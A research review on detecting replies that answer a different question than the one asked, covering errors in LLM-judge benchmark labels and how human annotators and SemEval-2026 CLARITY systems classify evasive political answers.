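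The work discussed here reports no 2026 scores for Focus. Land and Bikel ran 114 models on it, some from 2026, but published only each model's combined accuracy across all their benchmarks. Judges have probably improved since 2025, but the reversals within the Claude and Gemini families are a reason not to assume that any particular model has.

### Errors in the answer key

Malik and colleagues checked by hand that their method of producing off-question answers worked, but did not check every item. An answer to an altered prompt may still answer the original one, and the answer to the original prompt may be poor. In either case, the benchmark can mark a judge wrong for a sensible choice.

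Land and Bikel looked for such errors by comparing how stronger and weaker models respond to each item. If a label is right, stronger models should agree with it more often. If stronger models agree with it *less* often, something is probably wrong. To measure this, they used a formula from educational testing for the probability that a model agrees with the label:

P(agree) = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

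Here θ is the model's general ability, b is the item's difficulty, a controls how steeply the curve changes, and σ is a function that rises from 0 to 1. The curve starts near c for weak models and approaches d for very strong ones. Land and Bikel fitted the curve to each item twice, once with d fixed at 1, so that the probability of agreement approaches 1 as ability grows, and once with d fixed at 0, so that it approaches 0. They flagged an item if the second curve fitted better.

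This flagged 42 of the 407 Focus items in the audit, or about 10%. A flag marks an item for review and doesn't prove an error. Across all the benchmarks, GPT-5.4 reviewed the arguments on both sides and judged that 81% of the flagged items had a wrong label or no clear answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. The researchers reviewed the 22 most suspicious Focus items themselves and found a mixture of wrong labels, correct labels and matters of taste.

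One of those items asks whether brain MRI scans ever involve dyes. The response the benchmark counts as correct stays on brain scans but makes medical mistakes. The best of the other responses is accurate, but it discusses MRI contrast agents in general and moves on to the liver and lymph nodes. Land and Bikel class this as a matter of taste because they ask which response is better overall. The label is easier to defend in a test of responsiveness, since a response can answer the question even if it contains errors. So some of the 42 flagged labels may be correct about responsiveness and wrong only about quality.

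In a contrasting item, a user describes an imaginary 2016 in which the president of a very powerful country threatens to use nuclear weapons against anyone who imposes sanctions. The response labeled correct objects that no responsible government would do this. One of the responses labeled off-question accepts the scenario and works through ten likely consequences. If the user wanted an analysis of the scenario, the benchmark has rewarded a response that was written for the original prompt but does not answer it.

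The audit also casts doubt on the top score. Across the flagged items in the preference benchmarks, the Skywork model that scored 98.4% on Focus agreed with the suspect labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for other reward models. Its very large training set, which draws on public preference data, may overlap with the benchmarks, or its developers may have tuned it, directly or indirectly, to do well on them. Skywork has not released the training data for this version, so outsiders can't check. If half of the 42 flagged Focus labels were wrong, a flawless judge would score only about 95%. Several other reward models also score above that, so either most of the flagged labels are right about responsiveness, or high scores on Focus partly reflect agreement with incorrect labels.

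### Polish, length and usefulness

LLMBar gives the best evidence that polish misleads judges, because its NEIGHBOR subset deliberately sets polish against responsiveness. A judge that relies on polish will normally be right about most ordinary pairs, since models that write well also tend to follow instructions well. It can go wrong when a capable model answers the wrong question, because the reply is fluent and well organised, with no visible errors in the text itself.

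Length can bias the judge in a similar way. In one benchmark item that Land and Bikel examined, about business etiquette in Japan, GPT-4 had scored a list of 13 points above a short accurate answer, even though the list said that women are expected to take the lead in meetings, the reverse of the usual custom. The list's fault was a false statement rather than a substituted question, but a long reply can also hide a substitution because it is likely to mention every term in the question. A judge that favors thoroughness may give a low score to a one-word answer such as "No" even when it answers the question.

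A preference for the longer response is sometimes correct. In another item, the user asks for a program to find the common elements of two arrays. The response that the benchmark counts as correct is a single sentence that restates the task and contains no code. Only the longer response does what the user asked, by providing a working program. Telling judges to distrust length in general would therefore create new errors, so it is safer to tell them what counts as an answer.

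Judges may also prefer the reply that looks more useful, and sometimes they are right to. In one NEIGHBOR pair, a user asks why their 3D prints keep coming loose from the printing surface and how to fix the problem. The response written for this question offers little more than advice to use a smooth surface and a compatible material. The response written for a neighbour question, apparently about prints that warp, recommends glue, a hotter print bed, slower printing and a wider base. Loose and warped prints have many of the same causes, so this second response answers the posed question better than the first. Land and Bikel concluded that the benchmark's label was wrong. A judge would have rejected the better answer if it had compared the two questions instead of checking whether the reply settles the posed one.

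The reply about hospital admissions is a harder case because it may be useful without answering the question. A doctor might well prefer it to "The trial did not record deaths." If the judge is told to pick the reply the doctor would prefer, it measures helpfulness and will accept an answer to a different question.

Malik and colleagues found that reward models also slightly favour text from the model they were built on. A developer who checks a model with a reward model from the same family may therefore get a more lenient verdict. Automatic judges have sometimes even given good scores to outputs with no relevant content.

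### When there is nothing to compare

A judge that always picks the responsive reply from a pair may still be unable to tell whether a single reply is responsive. For reward models, this follows from how developers usually train them. The model gives response A the score r(A) and response B the score r(B), and training fits the probability that people prefer A:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))]

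The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 5 to both leaves it unchanged. This training therefore does nothing to make scores comparable across questions. The scores in this example are invented.

| Question | Responsive reply | Score | Substituted reply | Score | Probability of preferring the responsive reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the drug reduce deaths? | "No." | 0.4 | "The drug cut hospital admissions by 20%." | −0.6 | 73% |
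| What is the capital of France? | "Paris." | 3.1 | "France is in western Europe." | 1.8 | 79% |

The model ranks both pairs correctly and would score 100% on a benchmark. But no threshold works for single replies, because any threshold low enough to pass "No", at 0.4, also passes the reply about western Europe, at 1.8. Lambert and colleagues' results don't show how often this happens, because they scored each response separately, as a detector would, but counted only which of the two scores was higher.

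An LLM judge can give a verdict in words and has no such formal limit, but when it sees only one reply, it has nothing to contrast it with. A reply about admissions stands out beside a reply about deaths because the two differ in the detail that matters. On its own, it looks like a sensible report of a trial, and the judge has to notice without help that a word in the question is missing from the reply. This explanation fits Malik and colleagues' finding that judges often gave good and bad responses the same rating when they rated them one at a time. It also fits Furuhashi and colleagues' finding that selective checklists brought significant gains only in comparisons.

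Having the judge first write its own answer to the question about deaths might restore some of the contrast, because the judge can then compare that answer with the reply about admissions. Zeng and colleagues tested this mainly on pairs of replies, so its value for single replies has not been shown.

The wrong replies in these benchmarks are also unusually clean, since each is a complete answer to a different prompt. In real use, a reply may answer half of the question, drift to a neighbouring question in its last paragraph, or mention in passing that it has changed the subject. NEIGHBOR and Focus contain few such mixed replies because their builders wanted each item to have one clearly better response.

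Substitutions are much rarer in real use than in a benchmark where at least half the responses are wrong. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 real replies answer a different question, and that a judge catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It will flag 18 substitutions and 49 responsive replies, so only 27% of the replies it flags will be substitutions. With equal numbers of good and bad replies, the same judge would classify 92.5% of all replies correctly.

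A better test would present replies one at a time, include some that admit they are incomplete and some that correct the question's premise, and keep replies that answer a different question about as rare as they are in practice. People would have to label those replies first, and they do not always agree on whether a reply answers a question.

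## How people label whether a question was answered

Researchers have been labelling politicians' answers for more than thirty years, and their schemes for deciding whether a response answers a question are the most developed available. Annotators agree almost perfectly on some distinctions and poorly on others. Their disagreements limit any detector trained or tested on the labels.

### Replies and non-replies

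The psychologist Peter Bull developed an early scheme with Kate Mayer in 1993. A coder first identifies the questions, which include any utterance that requests information, whatever its grammar, such as "Tell me what you'll do about inflation." The coder then notes each question's form, which determines what counts as a reply. A yes-or-no question needs a yes or a no, a "who" or "when" question needs the missing item, and an either-or question needs a choice.

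Finally, the coder labels the response a *reply* if it gives the information requested and a *non-reply* if it gives none of it. Intermediate responses are incomplete, are interrupted, or only imply the answer. The full typology includes at least 35 ways of not replying.

Bull found that Margaret Thatcher, Neil Kinnock, John Major and Paddy Ashdown replied to an average of 46% of questions in 33 televised interviews. *SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in Bull's wider research, politicians gave clear replies to between 39% and 46% of questions, compared with between 70% and 89% for other people. Interviewers tend to ask politicians more hostile questions, so this gap does not show that politicians are evasive by nature. The reply rate also doesn't measure whether answers are true, so a false "yes" counts as a reply.

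### Open and covert evasion

In *Answers and evasions* (2001), the sociologist Steven Clayman studied how speakers avoid questions in more than 100 news interviews broadcast in the United States and England. Some of his examples resemble the neighbour questions that mislead automatic detectors. When an interviewer asked Senator Bob Dole whether he would like to see Paul Volcker reappointed to the Federal Reserve, Dole said he thought Volcker had been very effective. His reply answered a question about Volcker's record, so the interviewer had to ask again.

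John Deutch, the U.S. deputy secretary of defense, made a smaller change to the question in 1995, when an interviewer pressed him on whether American troops had been exposed to chemical weapons in the Gulf War. Deutch denied any "widespread use". When the interviewer asked whether there was any use at all, he denied "offensive use" by Iraqi troops. When asked about accidental exposure, he went back to "widespread". Each time, he answered a narrower question than the one posed and left open whether a few troops had been exposed.

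Clayman distinguishes open from covert resistance. A speaker who resists openly may ask permission to raise another point, play that point down as a quick comment, or justify departing from the question. Those who refuse to answer usually give a reason. In 1996, for example, Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin cited his policy of not commenting on what markets would do.

In covert resistance, the speaker doesn't acknowledge the change and may disguise it by repeating words from the question. When an interviewer asked the union leader Arthur Scargill to explain the difference between his Marxism and a colleague's Communism, Scargill began "The difference is" but then contrasted how the press described him with how he described himself. Clayman considers this a mild case because Scargill was rejecting an assumption in the question, but the response still repeats the question's wording without answering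 it.

The two categories correspond to open and undisclosed reframing. Bull sorts responses by a fixed definition, whereas Clayman calls a response evasive only if the people in the interview treat it as inadequate. By this standard, even a direct answer can be inadequate. In 1993 an interviewer asked Attorney General Janet Reno whether she had embraced censorship of television, and she replied "No." The interviewer pressed her for more, because news interviewers expect their guests to elaborate. A user who asks a language model a yes-or-no question, however, may be satisfied with one word.

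Clayman acknowledges that his approach has difficulty when an interviewer notices a covert evasion but lets it pass to keep the interview moving, because the transcript then contains no sign that anyone noticed.

### Nine types of response

In 2024, Thomas and colleagues introduced a simpler scheme for labelling thousands of responses and training classifiers. It has three levels of clarity, divided into nine types. The examples below are invented replies to the question "Which of the three doses reduced deaths?"

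| Level | Type | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear reply | Explicit | States the information in the form requested | "Only the high dose." |
| Ambivalent | Implicit | Conveys the information without stating it | "Patients needed the high dose to live any longer." |
| Ambivalent | General | Is too vague to provide the information | "Some doses worked better than others." |
| Ambivalent | Partial | Gives only part of the information | "Not the low one." |
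| Ambivalent | Dodging | Ignores the question | "The trial took place in twelve hospitals." |
| Ambivalent | Deflection | Starts on the subject but makes a different point | "We compared three doses, and all of them cut hospital admissions." |
| Clear non-reply | Declining | Acknowledges the question but refuses to answer | "I can't discuss that before we publish." |
| Clear non-reply | Claims ignorance | Admits to not knowing | "I don't know." |
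| Clear non-reply | Clarification | Asks what the question means | "Do you mean deaths from any cause?" |

Dodging, deflection, general replies and implicit replies are easy to confuse because none of them states the answer outright. A reader can work out the answer from an implicit reply, but a general reply addresses the question too vaguely for that. *CSE-UOI at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026), which describes a classifier for the scheme, gives the example of responding to "What's your plan?" with "We will use all tools available." A speaker who deflects takes up the subject of the question and then moves to another point, while one who dodges never takes it up.

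These boundaries are open to interpretation. The same team told its model that deflection means staying on topic but shifting the blame to others, which is much narrower than the original definition. It is also unclear how to label "The drug cut hospital admissions by 20%" as a response to "Did the drug reduce deaths?" It could be dodging because it doesn't mention deaths, or deflection because it discusses the right drug and trial. A detector for question substitution should count both types.

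The three levels alone are less useful for this purpose, because "ambivalent" includes both implicit replies, which answer the question, and dodging, which doesn't. Some readers would also expect dodging to count as a non-reply. In *CLaC at SemEval-2026 Task 6*, Turk, Miquet-Westphal and Kosseim (2026) classed responses that ignore the question as non-replies in their first classifier prompt, then followed the official scheme in a later version.

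### Labelling presidential interviews

The dataset contains 3,445 question-answer pairs from 287 interviews with George W. Bush, Barack Obama, Donald Trump and Joe Biden between 2006 and 2023. Interviewers often ask several questions at once, and a response that answers one and ignores another would be hard to label as a whole. Thomas and colleagues therefore had ChatGPT split these exchanges into single questions, each with the relevant part of the response.

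Three non-expert annotators checked the splits, added any questions that ChatGPT had missed and labelled each response. An expert with a background in political science trained them in daily sessions with quizzes, then checked their work every week to see whether their standards had drifted.

The annotators had both the original interview and ChatGPT's shorter version, so they might have read only the shorter one. To test this, the researchers added 31 items in which ChatGPT had altered the extracted pair to suggest the wrong label. The annotators still chose the right labels, which indicates that they were consulting the original text.

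Each annotator labelled about 1,150 pairs alone, so most labels reflect one person's judgement. All three also labelled a separate set of 317 pairs to measure agreement. For these pairs, the majority label became the official one, and the expert decided when all three disagreed.

Fleiss' kappa was 0.64 for the three levels and 0.48 for the nine types. The researchers also calculated kappa for pairs of labels to see which ones the annotators confused.

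| Labels compared | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|
| Clear reply and clear non-reply | 0.97 |
| Declining and dodging | 0.77 |
| Clear non-reply and ambivalent | 0.71 |
| Partial and implicit | 0.66 |
| Clear reply and ambivalent | 0.65 |
| General and explicit | 0.58 |
| General and deflection | 0.56 |
| General and implicit | 0.43 |

The figures of 0.65 and 0.71 follow Turk and colleagues, who cite the original 2024 results. Thomas and colleagues reverse the two figures in their 2026 paper.

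Annotators almost never confused a clear answer with an open refusal, since both are usually plain from the wording. The three lowest figures all involve general replies, probably because vagueness is a matter of degree. Disagreement between the general and implicit labels matters most for detecting question substitution, because an implicit reply answers the question and a general one does not.

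### What disagreement does to a detector

A rough calculation shows how much a kappa of 0.43 matters. Suppose that general and implicit replies are equally common, so that two annotators would agree half the time by chance. A kappa of 0.43 then means that they agree on 0.5 + 0.43 × 0.5 = 71.5% of the replies. If each reply has a correct label and each annotator independently chooses it with probability *a*, then

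a² + (1 − a)² = 0.715

because the two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong. The solution is *a* ≈ 0.83. A perfect detector would therefore match one annotator's labels only 83% of the time, and its score could not show that the remaining 17% were the annotator's mistakes. By the same calculation, the majority label of three annotators would be right about 92% of the time. With a kappa of 0.97, a single annotator would be right more than 99% of the time.

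Disagreement between annotators also affects what a detector learns. If one annotator labels a certain kind of vague reply "implicit" and another labels it "general", the detector may learn to imitate whichever annotator labelled more such replies. Automatic systems make most of their errors on the boundary between clear and ambivalent replies, where people also often disagree.

The calculation assumes that each reply has one correct label, but that assumption may be wrong. A listener who knows the subject better can infer an answer that another listener can't, as with the cardiologist who knows that fewer admissions mean fewer deaths. When both listeners' labels are reasonable, a majority vote hides the disagreement.

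Thomas and colleagues dealt with this differently in a new test set of 237 pairs, each labeled by two annotators. They counted a classifier's label as correct if it matched either annotator's. This is fairer to the classifier, but when one annotator thought the speaker had answered and the other didn't, either judgment counts as correct.

*PolERo* (2026), a dataset of Romanian political responses, also uses the scheme's levels and types. A linguist who works as a translator first adapted the definitions and settled boundary cases.

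### Judging the answer and the motive

Thomas and colleagues avoided asking annotators why a politician responded as they did, and they warn that the labels do not establish a speaker's honesty or intent. In *Did they answer?* (2021), Ferracane, Durrett and colleagues asked about both the response and the motive, and measured how much the annotators disagreed.

One dataset contains the first 50 questions and responses from each of 20 U.S. congressional hearings, or 1,000 pairs in total. Sixty-eight crowd workers who passed a qualifying test provided 6,207 judgements, three to seven per pair. For each response, the workers first chose what the witness had done, then what they thought the witness intended.

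| What the witness did | Sincere intent | Insincere intent |
|---|---|---|
| Answered | To answer directly | To say more than necessary in order to sway the audience |
| Shifted the question | To correct the question | To dodge the question |
| Could not answer | To be honest about it | To lie about it |

The workers disagreed on the combined label for 53.5% of the pairs. Ferracane and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to Fleiss' kappa but also works when the number of judgements varies. Alpha was 0.652 for what the witness did and only 0.376 for the intent.

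The two judgements were not fully separate in practice. In the most frequent disagreement, one worker saw a direct answer where another saw a dodge. For instance, when the witness John Koskinen responded, "We have never said we would not provide those", a worker who viewed him favourably took this as a factual answer, while one who viewed him unfavourably took it as an evasion.

Such attitudes explain only part of the disagreement. Workers' feelings about a witness were weakly related to the intent they chose, and grouping workers who felt the same way raised agreement only slightly. Of the workers who labelled more than one batch of questions, 59% reported a different attitude at some point.

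Even unanimous judgements about intent can be unreliable. A questioner asked a witness, "And you spoke to their CEO immediately?" The witness began, "We shut down the app. We demanded—". All six workers labelled this a dodge, including some who viewed the witness favourably. But the dash marks an interruption, so the witness may have been about to answer.

Ferracane and colleagues also looked for words associated with each label. Some words indicated what a witness did, such as "yes" in direct answers, but they found none that indicated intent. When witnesses said they were unable to answer, the typical words were the same whether workers considered them honest or dishonest. This suggests that annotators who see only a language model's response would also have trouble telling misunderstanding from deliberate reframing.

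### When listeners miss a substituted question

Ordinary listeners often don't compare the answer with the question, as annotators know they are supposed to, and may not notice when a speaker answers a different question. Rogers and Norton tested this in *The Artful Dodger* (2011) with a staged political debate in which the second speaker always gave the same answer about universal health care. Some participants heard a moderator ask him about health care, and others heard the moderator ask about illegal drug use. Afterwards, participants tried to identify which of four questions the moderator had asked.

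When 48 other people read the answer on its own, 94% matched it to the health care question. Yet participants who had heard the drug question often failed to remember it, and many thought it had been about health care.

| Study and condition | Remembered the question when he answered it | Remembered it when he answered a similar one |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1: no special instructions | 88% | 39% |
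| Study 1: told to consider whether they liked the speakers | 78% | 25% |
| Study 2: audio only | 82% | 54% |
| Study 3: video | 84% | 67% |
| Study 4: question not shown during the answer | 85% | 39% |
| Study 4: question shown during the answer | 95% | 88% |

People who guessed would pick the drug question 25% of the time. In Study 1 (333 participants), telling people to check whether the speakers answered their questions raised the share who remembered the drug question to 69%. In Study 4 (288 participants), displaying the question on the screen throughout the answer raised that share from 39% to 88%.

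Study 2 added a third version, in which the moderator asked about the War on Terror. In that version, 70% of participants remembered the question, compared with 54% for the drug question. Participants also rated the speaker's trustworthiness, likeability, honesty and ability on a six-point scale. His average rating was 3.46 when he answered the question asked, 3.28 when he answered a similar one and 2.75 when he answered a very different one. The first two averages did not differ significantly, so answering a similar question did not clearly lower his ratings.

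Poor delivery did lower the speaker's ratings. In Study 3, he was rated 2.78 when he answered the health care question in the same words but added pauses and "um"s, and 3.24 when he fluently answered the wrong question. LLM judges showed a similar weakness when they preferred a polished response that followed the wrong instruction over a plainer one that followed the right one.

Rogers and Norton treated remembering the question as detecting the dodge, but someone may remember the question and still think the answer was close enough. In Study 4, people could reread the question while the speaker talked, so they would probably have remembered it better even if they never compared it with the answer. The size of the effect is also uncertain. The share of people who remembered the question without help ranged from 39% to 67% across Studies 1, 3 and 4, even though all three used the same video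 of the speaker answering the wrong question.

Still, the results support keeping the question visible to anyone who labels responses and asking them specifically whether the response answers it. The full wording matters. Rogers and Norton point out that television captions often reduce a question to a phrase such as "the economy", which could make a dodge harder to spot. A label such as "effects of the drug" would have the same drawback for someone checking whether a model answered a question about deaths.

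### Instructions for rating model responses

People who rate language models' responses often judge more than whether the question was answered. OpenAI's raters for InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, ranked responses with helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness in mind. Their instructions defined helpfulness to include answering the question the user meant to ask, even if the user had worded it badly. This is sensible for making a useful assistant, but it means that a response can rank higher for departing from the literal question. The raters also made a separate yes-or-no judgement of whether a response failed to follow the correct instruction, which is closer to a measure of responsiveness.

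Annotators tend to agree more when their instructions are narrower. The experts who checked LLMBar, for example, agreed far more often than annotators had in earlier benchmarks based on general preferences. The instructions can't explain all of that difference, because LLMBar had already been filtered to remove pairs without a clearly better response.

The graders who checked CONSTRAINT SCORE worked through a list of requirements. This method makes a grader's reasoning easier to inspect, but two graders who write different lists may score the same response differently.

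Raters may also disagree less if they give separate scores for answering the literal question and for meeting the user's evident need. With a single score, one rater might pass a response that discusses better trials than the one the user asked about, and another might fail it, even though they agree on what it contains.

### Designing a more reliable scheme

The studies used different texts, training and measures of agreement, so their figures are not strictly comparable. Within each study, though, people agree most when a label depends on wording they can point to, such as an open refusal. They agree less about whether a vague reply is specific enough, and least about a speaker's motive.

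Using fewer labels also raises agreement, from 0.48 for nine types to 0.64 for three levels. This is an improvement only if the merged labels still record what the detector needs. For question substitution, it would make more sense to group dodging with deflection than with implicit answers.

The boundary between implicit and general replies would remain a problem, because it separates responses that answer the question from those that don't. One way to make it more concrete would be to replace the choice of label with three smaller tasks:

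1. Note whether the response openly leaves the question unanswered, and mark the words that show this.
2. Write down the answer that the response gives to the posed question, or "none".
3. If there is none, write down a question that the response does answer.

For "Patients needed the high dose to live any longer", annotators would probably all write "the high dose" in the second step. For "Some doses worked better than others", they would write "none" or guess at different doses. Whether they named the same answer would show whether the reply implied one or was only general. The third step would distinguish a vague reply from one about hospital admissions. None of these studies tested this procedure, and it would take longer than choosing a label.

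Whatever the procedure, it helps to have several people label the same responses and to keep each person's label. A developer can first test a detector on the responses that everyone labelled the same way, where a mismatch with the label is most likely to be the detector's error. The developer can then check whether the detector is less confident on the responses where people disagreed.

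## Classifying evasive answers automatically

In early 2026, 41 teams competed to label evasive answers automatically. Thomas and colleagues ran the competition, called CLARITY, as part of SemEval, a yearly series of shared tests for language-processing software. Each system read a question and a US president's answer, then assigned the answer one of the three levels of clarity. In a second contest, 33 teams built systems to assign one of the nine types of response.

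Teams developed their systems on the interviews that annotators had already labelled. The final test used the newer set of 237 pairs with two annotators each, which the organisers drew from 43 interviews. These are some of the macro-F1 scores:

| Team or system | Method | Three levels | Nine types |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeleAI | Prompts in stages, type first | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| AsymVerify | GPT-5.2, with re-checks | 0.85 | Not entered |
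| CSE-UOI | Two models vote, type first | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| CLaC | Three models vote | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| KCLarity | GPT-5.2, one prompt with a few short examples | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Organisers' baseline | Llama 70B, trained on the labelled interviews | 0.68 | 0.68 |

For comparison, a program that called every answer ambivalent would score about 0.22 on the three levels.

The baselines should be treated with some caution because they come from the organisers' 2024 paper, which predates the new test pairs. Tran Tan and Dinh Thien (2026), in *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6*, report that the organisers later revised them to 0.82 for the levels and 0.57 for the types. The winner beat the original baseline by 21 points on levels but only matched it on types. It beat the revised baselines by 7 points on levels and 11 on types, while GPT-5.2 with a single prompt scored below both.

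### How the scoring rule raises scores

A label counted as correct if either annotator had chosen it. *CSE-UOI at SemEval-2026 Task 6* lists how often each type appears among the accepted labels, and the counts add up to 282 for 237 pairs. So 45 pairs had two accepted types, and either one earned full credit. A system that always chose the same label as one annotator would score 100%, even though it would match the other annotator on only 192 pairs (81%).

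The rule seems to have mattered only for the nine types. CSE-UOI's table of right and wrong levels gives each pair a single official level, and one can reproduce the team's score of 0.85 from it.

Annotators also agreed more often on the new pairs than on the old ones. On the older test set of 308 pairs, all three annotators chose the same type for 41% of pairs, and only two of the three agreed for 49%. Any two annotators therefore agreed on about 57% of pairs, compared with 81% on the new set. This may be one reason systems did better on the new pairs. The winner's score on levels rose from 0.81 during development to 0.89, and GPT-5.2's rose from 0.63 to 0.74.

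None of the 282 accepted labels is "deflection", although that type made up about 7% of the older test set, and this is very unlikely to be chance. The new annotators probably used "dodging" for answers that the earlier ones would have called deflection. If so, a system that had learned the older distinction lost marks for applying it. If the macro average over the nine types counts deflection as zero, no system could have scored above 0.89.

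### Type first, level second

Shi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *TeleAI at SemEval-2026 Task 6*, present the winning system as a way of spending more reasoning on uncertain cases. It works in three stages:

1. A language model decides whether the speaker declined to answer, claimed ignorance, asked for clarification or did something else. It also states its confidence.
2. If the model chose one of the three kinds of non-reply with medium or low confidence, it decides again among all nine types. The program assembles a new prompt for this, with definitions, advice on what tends to get confused with the first label, and borderline examples.
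3. If the model chose "something else", it uses a similar prompt to pick one of the six remaining types.

A fixed table then converts the type into a level. Suppose the question is "Did the drug reduce deaths?" and the answer is "The drug cut hospital admissions by 20%." The model should choose "something else" in the first stage and then choose between dodging and deflection. Both types count as ambivalent, so confusing them doesn't change the level.

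CSE-UOI's system predicts the type first, and 58.5% of the wrong types it predicted still belonged to the right level. If a similar system gets 60% of types right, it will get about 83% of levels right (0.60 + 0.40 × 0.585).

Four of the top seven teams derived levels from types, which Thomas and colleagues conclude is easier than predicting levels directly. A likely reason is that the types are easier to recognise than the level "ambivalent", which groups implied answers with dodging. The arithmetic above can't be the reason, because a system that predicts levels directly can't confuse two types either.

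Turk and colleagues found evidence for this explanation when they asked GPT-5 only for the level but added descriptions of the types to the level definitions. Its score on development data rose from 0.64 to 0.72, mainly because of these descriptions. Much of the benefit may therefore come from telling the model about the types, whether or not it has to name one.

Direct comparisons of the two orders have produced different results. In their 2024 paper, the organisers got better scores for levels by predicting the type first. *KCLarity at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Sage and Greco, 2026) found almost no difference with RoBERTa-large, a much smaller language model, which scored 0.661 when trained to predict the type first and 0.658 when trained to predict the level directly. The ranking of the leading teams doesn't show which order is better, because the teams also used different models, prompts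 and examples.

### Re-checking uncertain labels

AsymVerify came second without predicting types. GPT-5.2 first assigns a level, then re-examines that choice if its confidence was medium or low. If it chose clear reply or clear non-reply, it checks for ambiguity. If it chose ambivalent, it checks for a direct answer it may have missed. Skipping the confident cases roughly halves the number of calls to the model.

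Sage and Greco got 0.74 from the same model with one prompt, which is 11 points lower. Their wording was different and they had the model label several pairs at once, which may explain some of the gap.

CSE-UOI corrected uncertain labels without querying the models again. It ran Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash five times each on every pair. Gemini tended to write more when an answer was ambiguous, so if its responses were not among the shortest quarter and Grok's five labels were not unanimous, the program changed Gemini's vote to "ambivalent". This corrected a net eight labels out of 237 and raised the score from 0.81 to 0.85. Having the two models debate did not help, since on the development data it corrected eight labels and made eight others wrong.

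### Smaller models trained on the interviews

About 14 teams relied mainly on *encoders*, comparatively small models that learn to assign labels from examples. Most scored around 0.75 on the three levels. *Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) reports 0.76 for a typical encoder, trained with extra examples that Gemini 3 wrote for the rarer labels. The best encoder reached 0.81 with a far more elaborate design. No encoder scored above 0.50 on the nine types.

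The length of presidents' answers does not seem to explain why encoders fail. Around 30% of the training pairs are too long for a standard encoder to read in full, but when Turk and colleagues tried an encoder built for long texts, it scored slightly lower than their best standard one (0.64 against 0.65).

Supplying everything the interviewer had said, rather than only the question under assessment, raised the average score of the prompted models by 4.7 points and lowered that of the encoders by 2.4. The prompted models, which are larger, could evidently use the added context to interpret the question, while it mostly interfered with the encoders' classifications. This gives the prompted models a considerable advantage as detectors in long conversations.

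### What the systems confuse

Few systems mistake an answer for an open refusal. CSE-UOI's final system made 37 errors on the three levels. Twenty-nine confused clear replies with ambivalent ones, and none confused clear replies with clear non-replies. On the older set, the system misclassified 11% of the pairs on which annotators were unanimous and 33% of those on which they were split.

Accuracy on each type gives a better idea of how well these models would detect question substitution. This table shows how often CSE-UOI's two models labelled each type correctly on the new pairs.

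| Type | Pairs | Grok 4.1 Fast | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 84 | 88% | 98% |
| Dodging | 94 | 36% | 57% |
| Implicit | 23 | 52% | 57% |
| Partial | 23 | 9% | 26% |
| General | 19 | 63% | 58% |
| Declining | 20 | 65% | 70% |
| Claims ignorance | 10 | 100% | 80% |
| Clarification | 9 | 100% | 100% |

Both models recognised every request for clarification, though there were only nine. The two models missed 43% and 64% of the dodging answers, the type closest to question substitution.

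Some of those misses matter less than others. In an example from Tran Tan and Dinh Thien, a speaker who was asked whether someone owed an apology said he had "meant nothing personal" and then defended the PATRIOT Act, a surveillance law, for about 200 words. Grok-4-Fast labelled the answer "deflection", treating the opening remarks as an acknowledgement of the question. The annotators labelled it "dodging" because the defence of the law had replaced the original subject. A detector of question substitution should count both types, so this error does little harm.

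Mistaking dodging for an implicit answer is much worse, because an implicit answer does answer the question. On the older test set, Grok-4-Fast labelled only 19% of dodging answers correctly, and its most frequent wrong label for them was "implicit". It often labelled vague answers "implicit" too. Tran Tan and Dinh Thien suspect that step-by-step reasoning leads the model to read a specific meaning into general language.

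That seems plausible, since a model that searches for an implied answer can usually construct one. CSE-UOI's prompt may encourage this. Its example of an implicit answer to "Do you support the bill?" is "I've always stood with working families on this issue", with the explanation that this implies support. But a politician who opposed the bill could say the same thing. One safeguard would be to have the model also look for the opposite answer, and count an answer as implied only if the reply rules out the opposite.

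### Other speakers

The interviews cover only four presidents, and a system may learn the habits of individual speakers. Sage and Greco partly tested this by choosing the best version of their encoder using presidents it had not trained on, and its score on the levels fell from 0.66 to 0.62. The final test data were the same in both cases, so this is only indirect evidence of how the encoder would handle a new speaker.

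Sage and Greco also tried training RoBERTa-large on business executives' answers before training it on the presidents' answers. The executives' answers came from earnings calls, where financial analysts question a company's executives about its results. Al Nuaimi and colleagues released this dataset in 2025, with the answers labeled as direct, intermediate or fully evasive. The extra training consistently lowered the model's score on the presidents' answers.

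They did not establish whether the subject matter or the training settings caused the problem. The labels may also have contributed. Sage and Greco match "fully evasive" with CLARITY's "clear non-reply". But an executive who ignores a question and talks about something else is surely being evasive, and that answer would count as ambivalent under CLARITY. If the labels are mismatched in this way, the first round of training taught the model a boundary that the second round had to undo.

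### From presidents to language models

All of these systems labelled answers given by people, as did *Prompt-Based Clarity Evaluation and Topic Detection in Political Question Answering* (2026), which compares automated labels with human ones on the same interviews. None of these experiments shows how well the systems would label text written by a language model, and there are several reasons to expect worse results.

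The most serious problem is that a model often substitutes a question without appearing to evade anything. In the earlier example of two cars driving away from each other, a model that remembers the original problem may say that they will meet "after 2.3 hours." This is the kind of information requested, a time, so a CLARITY system would probably label the answer explicit. The scheme records whether the speaker supplied the kind of information the interviewer wanted, and it has no label for a correct answer to a slightly different question.

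A reply that answers a neighbour question is also hard to classify. Suppose a question about deaths gets the reply "The drug cut hospital admissions by 20%." This is too precise to be a general answer, and it isn't deflection because CSE-UOI's prompt requires deflection to blame someone. If the topic is classified as the drug's effects rather than deaths, the reply may be labelled an implicit answer. Presidents who dodge a question often move much further from it than this.

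The systems are also designed for data in which evasion is common. Only about 31% of the training answers are clear replies, and some teams included the label frequencies in their prompts or instructed their models to be sceptical. A capable model answers most ordinary questions responsively, so the same prompt would probably wrongly flag many of its replies. CSE-UOI's correction has a related weakness. It sets its length threshold from the batch, so about three-quarters of the answers will always exceed it, even if all of them are direct. A good answer above the threshold would then avoid a vote for "ambivalent" only if Grok's results were unanimous.

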